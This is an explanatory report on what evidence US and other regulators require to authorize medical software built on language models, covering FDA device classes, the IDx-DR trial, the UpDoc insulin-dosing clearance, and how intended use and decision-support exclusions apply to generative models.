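# What evidence a regulator would need to authorize a language model for clinical use

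## How medical software is authorized and how a language model differs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which legally include some software. A company that wants to sell diagnostic software generally has to give the FDA evidence that it is safe and works. MedTech Dive reported that by August 2026 the agency had authorized more than 1,000 devices that use artificial intelligence, most of them without generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or sound). The typical AI device is a predictive model, which takes in a scan or a set of measurements and returns one of a fixed set of outputs, such as a score or a yes/no finding. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes in and produces free text. The FDA's rules of evidence predate both technologies and suit predictive models far better than language models.

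### Devices, classes and routes to market

US law treats an instrument, machine or similar article as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Software can meet that definition, although Congress has excluded some programs, such as those for clinic administration.

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023) gives the elastic bandage as an example of class I (low risk), the stethoscope of class II (moderate risk) and the silicone gel-filled breast implant of class III (high risk). Makers in all three classes must meet the general controls, which include registering with the FDA, following good manufacturing practice and reporting injuries, unless a regulation exempts them. For class II, the FDA adds special controls specific to the type of device, such as performance standards,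 patient registries, special labelling and required premarket data (FDA, *Regulatory Controls*). A class III device also needs premarket approval, the most demanding review.

Most class I devices reach the market without any review. For the rest there are three routes:

- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices. The maker has to prove the safety and effectiveness of the device on its own evidence.
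- **510(k) clearance** is for low- or moderate-risk devices that resemble something already legally on the market, called the predicate. The maker shows "substantial equivalence": the same intended use, and no technological difference that raises different questions of safety and effectiveness.
- **De Novo classification** is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no predicate.

The De Novo route exists because, by law, any type of device that was not on the market before the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 is automatically placed in class III, however harmless it may be. Congress created the route in 1997 so that the FDA could move such a device down to class I or II, and in 2012 it let makers apply directly, without first failing a 510(k) review. A device authorized this way can serve as a predicate, as Sarata explains, so the first maker does the hard work of gathering evidence and later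 makers can compare their devices with the first.

### The standard of evidence

The general standard for devices is "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", and a 1978 FDA rule defines the two parts separately (FDA, 2012). There is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks, and that it is effective when its use will provide "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the target population. Both definitions apply to the device's intended uses and conditions of use, with adequate directions and warnings. A maker therefore has to prove a product safe for a particular use, because it cannot prove the product safe in general. A device that makes errors can still meet the standard if its benefits outweigh them.

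Only "valid scientific evidence" counts towards either finding. Besides randomized trials, this includes partially controlled studies, trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. It excludes isolated case reports, unsubstantiated opinion, and reports without enough detail for scientific evaluation. For effectiveness, the FDA relies mainly on well-controlled investigations unless it decides that other valid evidence is enough. A well-controlled investigation needs a stated method for choosing subjects, a comparison that permits quantitative evaluation, and precautions against bias. The test device must also be "standardized in its composition or design and performance", a condition that needed little discussion for physical devices such as pumps and lenses.

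### IDx-DR, the standard case

In April 2018 the FDA granted De Novo classification to IDx-DR, the first AI system the agency had authorized in any field of medicine to produce a diagnostic result without a clinician reading the images. The software detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Early treatment works well, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended. IDx-DR allows primary care offices to do the test.

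The device accepts only specific inputs and returns one of three fixed outputs. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's page that reproduces the FDA's decision summary, the software accepts four colour photographs, two of each retina, from one model of camera, the Topcon NW400. The patient must be an adult with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. If the photographs are good enough, the software reports either more than mild retinopathy, with the instruction "refer to an eye care professional", or a negative result, with the instruction "rescreen in 12 months", as quoted by the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018). Otherwise, it reports insufficient quality.

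*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the authorization. IDx, the system's maker, paid for the study, and the FDA advised on its design. Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 people in 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. An outside contractor locked the software before the study began and kept IDx away from it until the data were final.

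The trial also needed a reference standard, meaning the best available answer against which to mark the device right or wrong. At the same visit a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures of each retina with a different camera, plus a cross-sectional scan. Three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs on an established severity scale and settled each grade by majority vote, without seeing what IDx-DR had returned. That left 819 participants with both a grade and a result from the device:

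| | Experts found disease | Experts found none |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR: detected | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR: not detected | 25 | 556 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease that the test correctly flags, here 173 / (173 + 25), or 87.4%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease that the test correctly clears, here 556 / (556 + 65), or 89.5%. Neither number means much alone, because a device that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity as the safety measure because a missed patient may go untreated, whereas healthy people who are wrongly flagged mostly just get an unnecessary eye examination.

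The headline figures differ slightly, at 87.2% for sensitivity and 90.7% for specificity, because they come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model corrects for the deliberate recruitment of people with poorly controlled blood sugar, which the team needed to find enough cases. Both figures beat the targets set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below the target. The trial formally ruled out only a sensitivity under 75% and a specificity under 77.5%.

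Such a design nearly settles how accurate a device like this is. Every disease result is either right or wrong against the experts' grade, so the counts of true and false positives and true and false negatives describe its accuracy completely. The trial drew its patients, camera and operators from the setting where clinics would use the product, so the error rates should hold for later patients within a calculable margin. The trial also tested the same software that was sold. One reading per patient fairly represents what the device does, because its results were consistent when repeated. In a side study, staff photographed 24 people ten times each. Every usable set of images gave the same result for 23 of them, and the remaining person got one discordant result in ten.

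The consequences of error were also easy to reason about. The FDA noted that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a repeat screening offers another chance to catch a missed case, and that a false alarm leads to an examination people with diabetes should have every year anyway.

Even this evidence had gaps. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the clinics, where novices took the pictures and the experts had better images to judge. The trial did not follow participants to see whether their sight was saved, so the link between accurate detection and benefit rests on older research into early treatment. IDx-DR is also designed to detect only diabetic retinopathy. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them got no referral. The labelling includes a warning that the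 device does not screen for glaucoma, which is a workable solution for a product with a single purpose.

The FDA then wrote the design into the special controls for the whole device type. Makers of retinal diagnostic software must report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values (how often a positive or negative result is correct) with confidence intervals, and must test how results vary with the user and the camera. IDx-DR's authorization opened the 510(k) route to later retinopathy detectors. The FDA's *TPLC* database lists such detectors, from AEYE Health among others, as substantially equivalent. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of AEYE Health's product, which again compared the software with expert graders at a reading centre, in more than 1,200 patients.

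Fixed inputs also make it possible to test a new version of the software on old data. When the maker of IDx-DR sought clearance for a new version in 2022, it ran the new software on the photographs from the original trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports that the new version had a sensitivity of 87.69% and a specificity of 90.07% on those photographs. Stored conversations are much harder to reuse for testing a new language model, because what a patient types next depends on the old model's last reply.

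### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a 300-token reply takes 300 runs.

Suppose the text so far ends with "This chest pain is most likely" and the model gives "muscular" a probability of 60%, "cardiac" 30% and "gastric" 10% (the figures are invented). The software could always choose the most likely token, but more often it samples, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "cardiac" comes up about three times in ten. The chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. A single early draw can therefore change the advice, since a reply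 that continues with "muscular" will probably go on to recommend rest and painkillers, while one that continues with "cardiac" will probably recommend an ambulance.

Developers control the randomness with a few settings. The main one is temperature, T, which enters where the scores z become probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 the example stays at 60, 30 and 10%. At T = 0.5 the same scores give roughly 78, 20 and 2%, and as T approaches zero the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisory committee on digital health, lists all three settings among the design details that a manufacturer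 might have to supply.

Training sets the probabilities a language model uses to choose each token. The model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and developers then usually train it further to give answers that people rate as helpful and correct. This makes true statements more likely, but the generation loop itself doesn't check finished sentences against a textbook or the patient's chart. Other software can fetch documents for the model to draw on, which often helps, although the model still generates its reply one token at a time from probabilities.

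The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write. In a medical product, it would typically include the company's standing instructions, perhaps some of the patient's records, and whatever the user has typed. The model processes all of this as one sequence, so the company's instructions make some responses more likely and others less likely, but they don't set a hard limit. The same FDA briefing warns that slightly rephrasing a request can change the response.

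The company selling the product usually did not build the model. It takes a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained by a developer such as OpenAI or Google, and adapts it by writing instructions, connecting it to medical sources or training it further on clinical examples. The seller may know little about the original training data and may not control later changes to the model, but it is still responsible for the product. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's account of the paper the FDA sought comment on that August, notes that the manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device, not just the foundation model.

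### Where the standard case breaks

Four features of language models undo the conditions that made the IDx-DR trial so informative:

- **Open inputs.** Users can type anything in any wording, so there is no equivalent of four photographs from one camera from which to draw a representative sample.
- **Variable outputs.** The same question can bring different answers, so one correct reply in a test does not establish what the next patient will read.
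- **Fluent false statements.** A model can put an invented fact in the same assured prose as a true one, and the reader gets no signal like IDx-DR's "insufficient quality".
- **A use that is hard to bound.** A model that can explain a blood test can usually also suggest a diagnosis or a drug, whatever the label gives as its purpose.

This variability is a problem for regulatory definitions as well as for statistics. The FDA's glossary defines a "locked" model as one that gives the same output each time for the same input and does not change with use. IDx-DR came very close to that in practice. A language model that samples its words does not meet the definition, even if its parameters never change, and it is hard to reconcile with the demand for a test device with standardized performance.

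A generative device may also need a different route to authorization than an older, non-generative device with exactly the same intended use. The FDA considers it likely that reviewers could find different technological characteristics that raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, which would rule out 510(k) clearance against the older device. The maker would then need De Novo classification or premarket approval, and De Novo is available only if general and special controls can adequately limit the risks. The FDA could base those controls for IDx-DR on error rates for each result because the device has a short list of possible results, which a model that replies in free text does not.

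So far the FDA has not lowered or replaced the standard. Covington reads the August 2026 discussion paper as a sign that the agency does not intend a distinct evidentiary standard for generative AI, though the FDA cautions in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that introduces the paper, that the paper sets neither policy nor expectations about evidence. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a commentary on a law firm's blog, regards the tests under consideration as essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. Lenz sees a harder problem in setting the pass marks before testing, because the FDA does not discuss how a maker should do this for a product whose outputs vary. IDx had two such marks, 85% and 82.5%, before the trial began.

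## What has been authorized so far and what has not

The FDA has cleared one product that, according to its maker, talks to patients through a large language model. The product, UpDoc, is a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The clearance letter (FDA, 2025) is dated December 23, 2025, but the company didn't announce the clearance until June 25, 2026. It described UpDoc as the first medical device software to use patient-facing language models, as the law firm McGuireWoods reported. The clearance had gone largely unnoticed until the announcement. Ten weeks after the FDA cleared UpDoc, Aguilar (2026) wrote in *HHS starts phasing out Claude*, a newsletter from the health news site STAT, that the agency had yet to authorize such a device.

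The government's count does not include UpDoc. In September 2026, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative-AI devices.

The disagreement may be over what counts as a generative-AI device. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024) defines it as one whose output or functions depend on a generative model. UpDoc may fall outside that definition if its language model only collects information and passes on a dose that other software has calculated. The spokesperson's reported statement did not mention UpDoc, so this is a guess at the department's reasoning. Either way, nobody claims that the FDA has authorized a system that answers open-ended medical questions.

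### How UpDoc arrives at an insulin dose

Two public documents describe the device: the company's summary, which the FDA published with its letter, and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Neither mentions a language model. Both describe a patient app, a web portal for clinicians, and a cloud application made up of a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" and a "Clinical Service".

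The clinician makes the treatment decisions in advance, using the portal to choose one of 14 insulins and set the starting dose, the maximum dose, the target range for blood glucose and the rule for changing the dose. The plan also covers what the app should do when glucose runs too low or too high, or when the patient reports particular symptoms.

The patient then uses a keypad, chat or voice to log glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken. A glucose meter or continuous monitor can also send readings directly. The cloud application calculates the next dose from these entries and the clinician's settings. Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, it changes the dose by no more than 20% at a time. It can raise the dose every three to ten days, depending on the insulin, and lower it daily. Repeated reductions trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that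 the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The calculation is deterministic, meaning that the same entries and settings always give the same dose. Under the FDA's conditions for later changes, every change must "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic". The language model handles the conversation, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers the same from patents. In its reading, the model turns speech into structured entries, a clinical algorithm evaluates them, and the conversational agent speaks the result. Innolitics acknowledges that patents do not prove how the cleared product works. News reports from 2024 linked the company to several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM, but the FDA's public documents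 do not name any model.

If that interpretation is right, the model cannot invent a dosing rule, but it can still cause a wrong dose. For example, a patient on 20 units with a target range of 80 to 130 mg/dL might say that this morning's reading was "one-fifteen". If the software records 150 instead of 115, the calculator receives a reading above the target range and may raise the dose, even though it applies the rule correctly. The 20% limit would cap that increase at four units, and averaging several readings would dilute a single mistake, but neither protects well against a recurring error.

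The agent could also misstate the calculated dose when it gives patients their new instructions by voice or chat. The company could guarantee that the dose is repeated exactly by having ordinary software insert the number into a fixed sentence, but the public documents don't show whether it does.

### What the testing covered

UpDoc's summary lists software testing, cybersecurity testing and human-factors testing, which checks whether intended users can do the important tasks safely. It states, "No clinical testing was performed." In their own summary, the reviewers entered "not applicable" under both clinical studies and non-clinical performance. They relied on the usability and software evidence.

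For the usability study, the company recruited qualified clinicians and adults with type 2 diabetes who varied in their experience of technology and in how well they managed the disease. The reviewers concluded that people could use the app without errors that would compromise safety, but they did not publish the number of participants, the tasks or the number of mistakes. Neither document gives an error rate for the conversation, such as how often the agent records a spoken glucose value incorrectly. The FDA may have seen such figures in the company's full submission, which is not public, but another company cannot learn from the public documents how accurate a conversation has to be.

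The same file includes a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorized along with the device. The plan lists changes the company may later make without a new submission, and some of its criteria are very strict. Data imported from a new source, for example, must match manually entered values exactly, with "zero tolerance for deviation". That criterion suits a data feed but would be hard to meet for speech recognition or free-text chat, which makes the missing error rate harder to overlook.

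Innolitics traces UpDoc back to a randomized trial at Stanford of a voice assistant that helped patients adjust their basal (long-acting) insulin. The trial ran from March 2021 to December 2022, enrolled 32 adults and followed each for eight weeks. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2023, and Sharif Vakili is now UpDoc's chief executive. Patients with the assistant reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, while the comparison group's median exceeded the 56-day follow-up. About 81% of the assistant group achieved glucose control, compared with 25% of the comparison group.

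These results support the idea behind UpDoc, that patients who speak to software regularly can follow a clinician's plan and reach the right dose sooner. They provide much less evidence about the safety of the cleared product. The trial ended before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the assistant in it was not the technology that the company described in 2024. The trial covered only basal insulin, but the clearance also covers mealtime and premixed insulins, which patients take on more complicated schedules. Only 16 patients used the assistant, so even if none had suffered serious harm, the true rate could have been as high as 17%. At that rate, a group of 16 would still have no cases of serious harm about one time in twenty (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05).

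The absence of a new trial is less surprising for a dose calculator than it would be for a diagnostic chatbot, because clinicians already adjust insulin by written rules and UpDoc applies a rule that the patient's own clinician has chosen. The conversation is the unfamiliar part, and a laboratory test with thousands of recorded utterances would probably reveal more about its errors than a small clinical trial.

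### Why a generative device may not match its predicate

UpDoc reached the market through 510(k) clearance, a route the FDA had suggested would be difficult for generative devices. If a device's technology differs from the predicate's but doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, the maker must still provide data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

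The FDA's doubts in its 2024 briefing arise from the technology, even when a generative device has the same intended use as its predicate. A generative device can vary its answers and can hallucinate, meaning it presents false or unsupported content as fact. This makes it difficult to show that the device stays within its intended use and gives reliable outputs, so a reviewer would have to ask questions that never arose for the predicate.

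In one of the FDA's examples, an ordinary app lets a user enter a herb and a drug, and reports whether the medical literature contains an interaction between them. The FDA generally doesn't enforce device requirements against such an app because the risk is low. A generative version might invent an interaction, or even direct the user to a different drug. Both versions would have the same label, but a reviewer would learn little about the generative one by testing the ordinary app's database.

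UpDoc's predicate is the d-Nav System, an insulin-dose calculator made by Hygieia, which the FDA cleared on February 4, 2019. Patients enter data into d-Nav by keypad. In its summary, UpDoc named voice and chat as a key difference and argued that its testing showed the app to be as safe as d-Nav. The only difference listed in the FDA's own comparison table is the set of supported insulins. The agency cleared UpDoc 85 days after receiving the submission.

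The most likely explanation for the clearance is that UpDoc's design left reviewers with the same central question as d-Nav, which was whether the calculator produces the right dose from the data and the clinician's plan. They could then treat the conversation as a new way of entering data and examine it through usability and software tests. Innolitics offers a similar explanation, but the FDA has not published its reasoning. Unlike a keypad, a conversational interface can mistake 115 for 150 or rephrase instructions. A reviewer who gave more weight to those failures could have decided that they raised different questions and sent UpDoc to De Novo classification.

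The route one company takes to authorization affects the rules available to later ones. When the FDA authorized IDx-DR through De Novo, it wrote special controls specifying what makers of similar software must measure. UpDoc instead joined an existing category for drug-dose calculators, under a regulation officially titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator". Innolitics notes that this regulation lacks the detailed list of controls that usually comes with a De Novo decision. The next maker of a conversational dosing app can therefore use UpDoc as a predicate, but will have no published rules for testing the conversation.

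That precedent is limited. DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) emphasizes the narrow scope and preset clinical parameters. Innolitics considers the category a poor fit for open-ended diagnosis, for software that chooses a therapy by itself and for an agent that can revise its own clinical algorithm. In each case, the model's text would contain the clinical judgement, so the comparison with a calculator would fail.

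### Devices that come close

Some authorized imaging devices also contain foundation models. In early 2025, for example, the imaging company Aidoc announced FDA clearance for software, built on the company's own foundation model, that flags possible rib fractures on CT scans. For testing, the form of a model's output matters more than its size or training. Aidoc's software gives a radiologist either a flag or no flag, so a tester can count the correct and incorrect results much as the IDx-DR investigators did.

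Nobody can yet use the FDA's public list to count devices that contain language models, because a device can contain one without the list showing it. UpDoc's entry, for example, does not mention its language model. *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*, an article from the software vendor IntuitionLabs, quotes the agency's plan to "explore methods to identify and tag" devices that incorporate foundation models, including language models.

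Free-text products are at an earlier stage. In March 2026, the startup RecovryAI announced that the FDA had given breakthrough designation to its chatbot for patients recovering from joint replacement, as Aguilar reported. The designation is for devices that could improve the treatment or diagnosis of serious conditions. It gives the company earlier and more frequent contact with reviewers, as well as priority review. It does not permit the company to sell the chatbot, which the company must still prove is safe and effective.

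MedTech Dive lists several other generative products with the same status. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners are each developing a feature that interprets chest X-rays and drafts the radiologist's report, and Modella AI has a tool that analyses pathology images together with clinical data. A drafted report is harder to evaluate than a rib-fracture flag because no single count of hits and misses covers all the ways it can be wrong, such as placing the right disease on the wrong side of the body, or describing one finding well and leaving out another.

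No AI device is authorized for mental health, although Steptoe notes that therapy and companionship ranked as the leading use of generative AI in a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* survey. Other generative health products operate without authorization, either because their stated use keeps them outside review or because they are part of a federal or state pilot.

### Europe and South Korea

The European Union has gone further than the United States in one respect. Prof. Valmed, a product that answers doctors' questions in free text, carries the CE mark, the sign that a device meets EU requirements. Its maker, the German company Validated Medical Information, announced the certification in early 2025. A clinician types a question, the software retrieves passages from a library of vetted medical documents, and a language model writes an answer from them.

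In the EU, the maker of any but the lowest-risk devices takes its technical file and clinical evaluation to a notified body, an organization designated by a national government to assess devices. If the notified body issues a certificate, the maker can apply the CE mark and sell the device throughout the EU. No central EU agency authorizes devices. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Prof. Valmed is in class IIb.

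Prof. Valmed covers a much broader range of subjects than UpDoc, since a doctor can ask it about almost any condition. Its limits are on who may use it and which documents it draws on. However, it is hard to use as evidence of what a regulator should require. The EU obliges makers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and class III devices, but not for class IIb software such as Prof. Valmed. Outsiders therefore know that a notified body found the evidence sufficient, but they cannot see the error rates it accepted.

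South Korea began with a guideline on the approval and review of generative-AI medical devices, which its Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published in January 2025 and presented as the first in the world. It covers which generative products count as devices and what manufacturers should submit, including evidence of performance and clinical validity. The guideline does not itself authorize any product, but it gives Korean applicants a document to work from that American applicants do not have.

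### What the advisory committee asked for

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, devoted its first meeting, on November 20 and 21, 2024, to generative-AI devices. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) records the committee's advice, which does not bind the agency but is the most detailed public list of what experts thought an applicant should provide.

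The committee wanted the maker to begin by describing precisely the device's specific use and setting, the expertise and training the user needs, and whether a human checks the output. The maker should also describe the data behind the device, including the patients' demographics and where they received care. For the foundation model, the committee asked for its known failure modes, the restrictions on its inputs and outputs, and whether it is locked or can change. A standard data sheet could hold much of this.

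The members kept the familiar performance measures, such as sensitivity and specificity for a diagnostic device. They added repeatability and reproducibility, meaning how closely the outputs agree when the same person or different people repeat a test, and hallucination rates, error rates and the severity of errors. They also asked for stress tests, unusual cases that might expose rare failures, and results in different populations and settings. The application should include a plan for monitoring the device after launch, particularly when little is known about the foundation model.

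UpDoc's public file contains only some of this. The comparison is a little unfair, because the file summarizes a longer submission and the FDA may not consider UpDoc a generative-AI device.

| The committee asked for | UpDoc's public file contains |
|---|---|
| Use, setting, users and human role | A full description |
| Repeatability and reproducibility | No results for the conversation |
| Hallucination and error rates | No figures |
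| Results in different populations | A usability study with varied patients, but no separate results |
| Information about the foundation model | No mention of a model |
| A monitoring plan | A plan for making changes, but none for monitoring performance |

The committee advised that riskier devices should need more evidence. It listed hallucination rates among the things to report, but it did not propose an acceptable rate or explain how to weigh one dangerous hallucination against many harmless ones. A manufacturer could therefore follow the whole list and still not know whether its results were good enough.

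FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024) also record that Thomas Radman asked whether generative AI should have unbounded outputs or a narrower focus. Noah Zimmerman, a speaker from the public session, answered that both were feasible, depending on the intended use. For models whose training was not fully clinical, Pratik Shah suggested either narrowing the model's scope or replacing traditional measures with preference testing, in which people choose between outputs. UpDoc is an example of narrowing. Preference testing could accommodate a broader product, but a patient may prefer the more fluent of two answers even when it is wrong.

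### The discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA took up these problems again on August 18, 2026 in its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington notes that many in the industry had expected draft guidance, the usual step before the agency finalizes its recommendations. Instead, the FDA asked 26 questions, by Lenz's count, and took comments until October 19. Reuter (2026) reported in November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that patients, health care providers and device companies had sent in hundreds of comments.

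The approach under discussion would judge a device by its competence, an idea the FDA took loosely from the training and examination of doctors. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) also describes the approach as competency-based. According to MedTech Dive, the reason for this approach is that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. The maker would first run the device on benchmarks, which are reusable sets of test cases, and then carry out what the agency calls clinical confirmation.

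In the paper, the FDA proposes to grade risk by what the software does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output, but Covington points out that the agency doesn't tell applicants what evidence each level of risk requires. The paper also doesn't explain how these levels correspond to the three device classes or settle which generative products are medical devices. The FDA leaves open whether it already has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses or would need new powers.

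Formal guidance may be years away. Covington compares the paper with the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices, which appeared in 2019. An action plan followed in 2021, and the main guidance documents came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. It authorized its first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had formally provided for them. If guidance on generative AI follows the same course, files like UpDoc's will be the main guide for some time, even though they disclose little.

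### Refusals, missing evidence or no applications

The FDA has not authorized a broader system, possibly because it refused applications, companies lacked the evidence, or companies never applied. The public record supports some of these explanations much more than others.

Refusals are the hardest to assess because the FDA's public databases list the devices it has authorized, but not the submissions it turned down or that companies withdrew. Some applications may therefore have failed without outsiders knowing. The lawyers and executives who spoke to MedTech Dive described companies holding back and did not mention a rejected product. The breakthrough designations also suggest that the agency has not ruled out considering generative devices, but they are weak evidence because they don't commit it to anything.

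General-purpose chatbots lack authorization because their developers have not applied for it. The FDA observes that developers generally do not intend their foundation models for use as medical devices. The agency reviews a product for the intended use its maker proposes, so a developer that proposes no medical use has nothing to submit. ChatGPT's lack of authorization therefore does not reflect an FDA judgment about the quality of its medical answers.

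Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that until the FDA clarifies what it wants, many companies with dedicated medical products are concentrating on administrative tools and other software that does not trigger device rules. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. The first applicant would pay for evidence that also helps its competitors. Aidoc, however, is not waiting. Its chief executive, Elad Walach, called specific guidance helpful but not critical.

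Much of this caution comes from missing evidence. In its 2024 briefing, the FDA acknowledged that existing quantitative methods might not fully assess a generative device and that some intended uses might need new measures. A company can therefore test extensively without knowing which results would satisfy a reviewer.

Companies hesitate to apply because the agency has not defined what evidence is sufficient, and the agency has few applications from which to develop a definition. UpDoc was authorized by using a calculator for the clinical decision, which reviewers already knew how to assess. A company whose language model makes the diagnosis or chooses the treatment cannot do the same, and would have to supply the measurements that UpDoc's public file lacks.

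## Defining the intended use of a general-purpose model

Every test of a medical device depends on its intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers it. Suppose a 55-year-old man tells a chatbot that his chest has felt tight since breakfast. The chatbot replies that the common causes are muscle strain, acid reflux and heart disease, and that a doctor can tell them apart. That reply would be accurate in a health encyclopedia, but it fails dangerously as advice on whether to go to hospital, because he may still be at home an hour later. Nobody can score the reply without knowing the product's intended use.

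The intended use also determines which patients belong in a test and how much harm an error can do. IDx-DR's maker could state its use in a sentence, and the camera and the three fixed results largely kept the device to that use. A language model has no such built-in limits, so its maker has to set them and show that the product stays within them.

### How US law infers intent

US regulations define intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. "Objective" means that the FDA judges intent by outward evidence, not by what the company's staff privately had in mind. In its 2024 briefing, the FDA names three kinds of evidence: the company's statements about the product, the product's design, and the circumstances of its distribution.

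A company's claims are the easiest evidence of intended use to recognize. An advertisement with the words "check your symptoms" states a medical purpose. Design can also suggest a medical purpose, for example if the app opens with a diagram of the body and a question about where it hurts. So can distribution, if the company sells mainly to emergency departments. A disclaimer is also a claim and counts as evidence, but the regulator has to weigh it against everything else the company has said and done.

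A generative model's design is harder to use as evidence of its intended use. According to the briefing, it can be hard to tell whether a product is a medical device without adequate controls on what it will produce.

### Two products that slip out of their use

One of the FDA's examples is a product that summarizes a patient's conversation with a clinician. Suppose a patient mentions thirst and tiredness, and the doctor orders a blood test without naming a cause. If the summary reads "Assessment: type 2 diabetes", the product has made a diagnosis instead of recording the visit. Even if the blood test later confirms diabetes, the summary was outside the product's intended use, because nobody raised the diagnosis during the visit. A tester who checked only whether statements were medically correct would miss this failure.

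The other example is the herb-drug lookup app. A generative version that directed the patient to a different treatment would have a new function that makes it a device. A version that reported a false interaction would be performing its original function poorly and might still not meet the definition of a device, but the FDA questions whether it should be regulated as lightly as the ordinary version.

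A maker therefore needs to measure scope and accuracy separately. Better medical knowledge would reduce the false interactions, but it could easily increase the unrequested treatment advice, because a more capable model can suggest more treatments.

### The exclusion for clinical decision support

Some software that advises on diagnosis or treatment is not legally a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded decision-support software that meets all four of the Act's criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them, with dozens of examples.

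The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. A pattern is a series of repeated measurements, so readings from a continuous glucose monitor count, but a single laboratory glucose result does not. A photograph counts as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason. A chatbot can therefore meet this criterion if it reads a typed description of a rash, but not if it analyses a photograph of one.

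The software must also use medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines, whose relevance to care is supported by well-understood and accepted sources. This requirement is difficult to meet for a product built on a foundation model, because the seller may not know what was in the training data. In one FDA example, software that proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings remains under oversight if nobody can verify that its information comes from accepted sources. A product that retrieves and cites published guidelines would meet the requirement more easily than one that relies on what the model learned in training.

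The software must also support a health care professional's decision without directing it. A ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation meets this requirement, but a specific diagnosis or treatment order does not. Recommendations to patients or caregivers also fail, however cautiously worded, because Congress limited the exclusion to advice for professionals.

Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for the recommendation independently. The FDA suggests that the maker identify the inputs, describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, and show what is missing from the patient's data. In one example, a tool that ranks treatments for depression by outcomes in past studies fails this requirement because the clinician can't read the full studies or see which ones most resemble the patient's case. Software for urgent decisions also fails, because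 the clinician has no time to review the basis. A language model can produce a persuasive rationale for almost any recommendation, but that rationale is also generated text, and a clinician can't check it the way they can check a cited trial.

### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA had previously expected a list of options, and according to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics said this forced developers to invent choices where clinical guidelines pointed to one best path. Software that gives a single recommendation is still a device, because it fails the test of supporting a decision without directing it. But the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a tool may now recommend one antibiotic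 for a clinician to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

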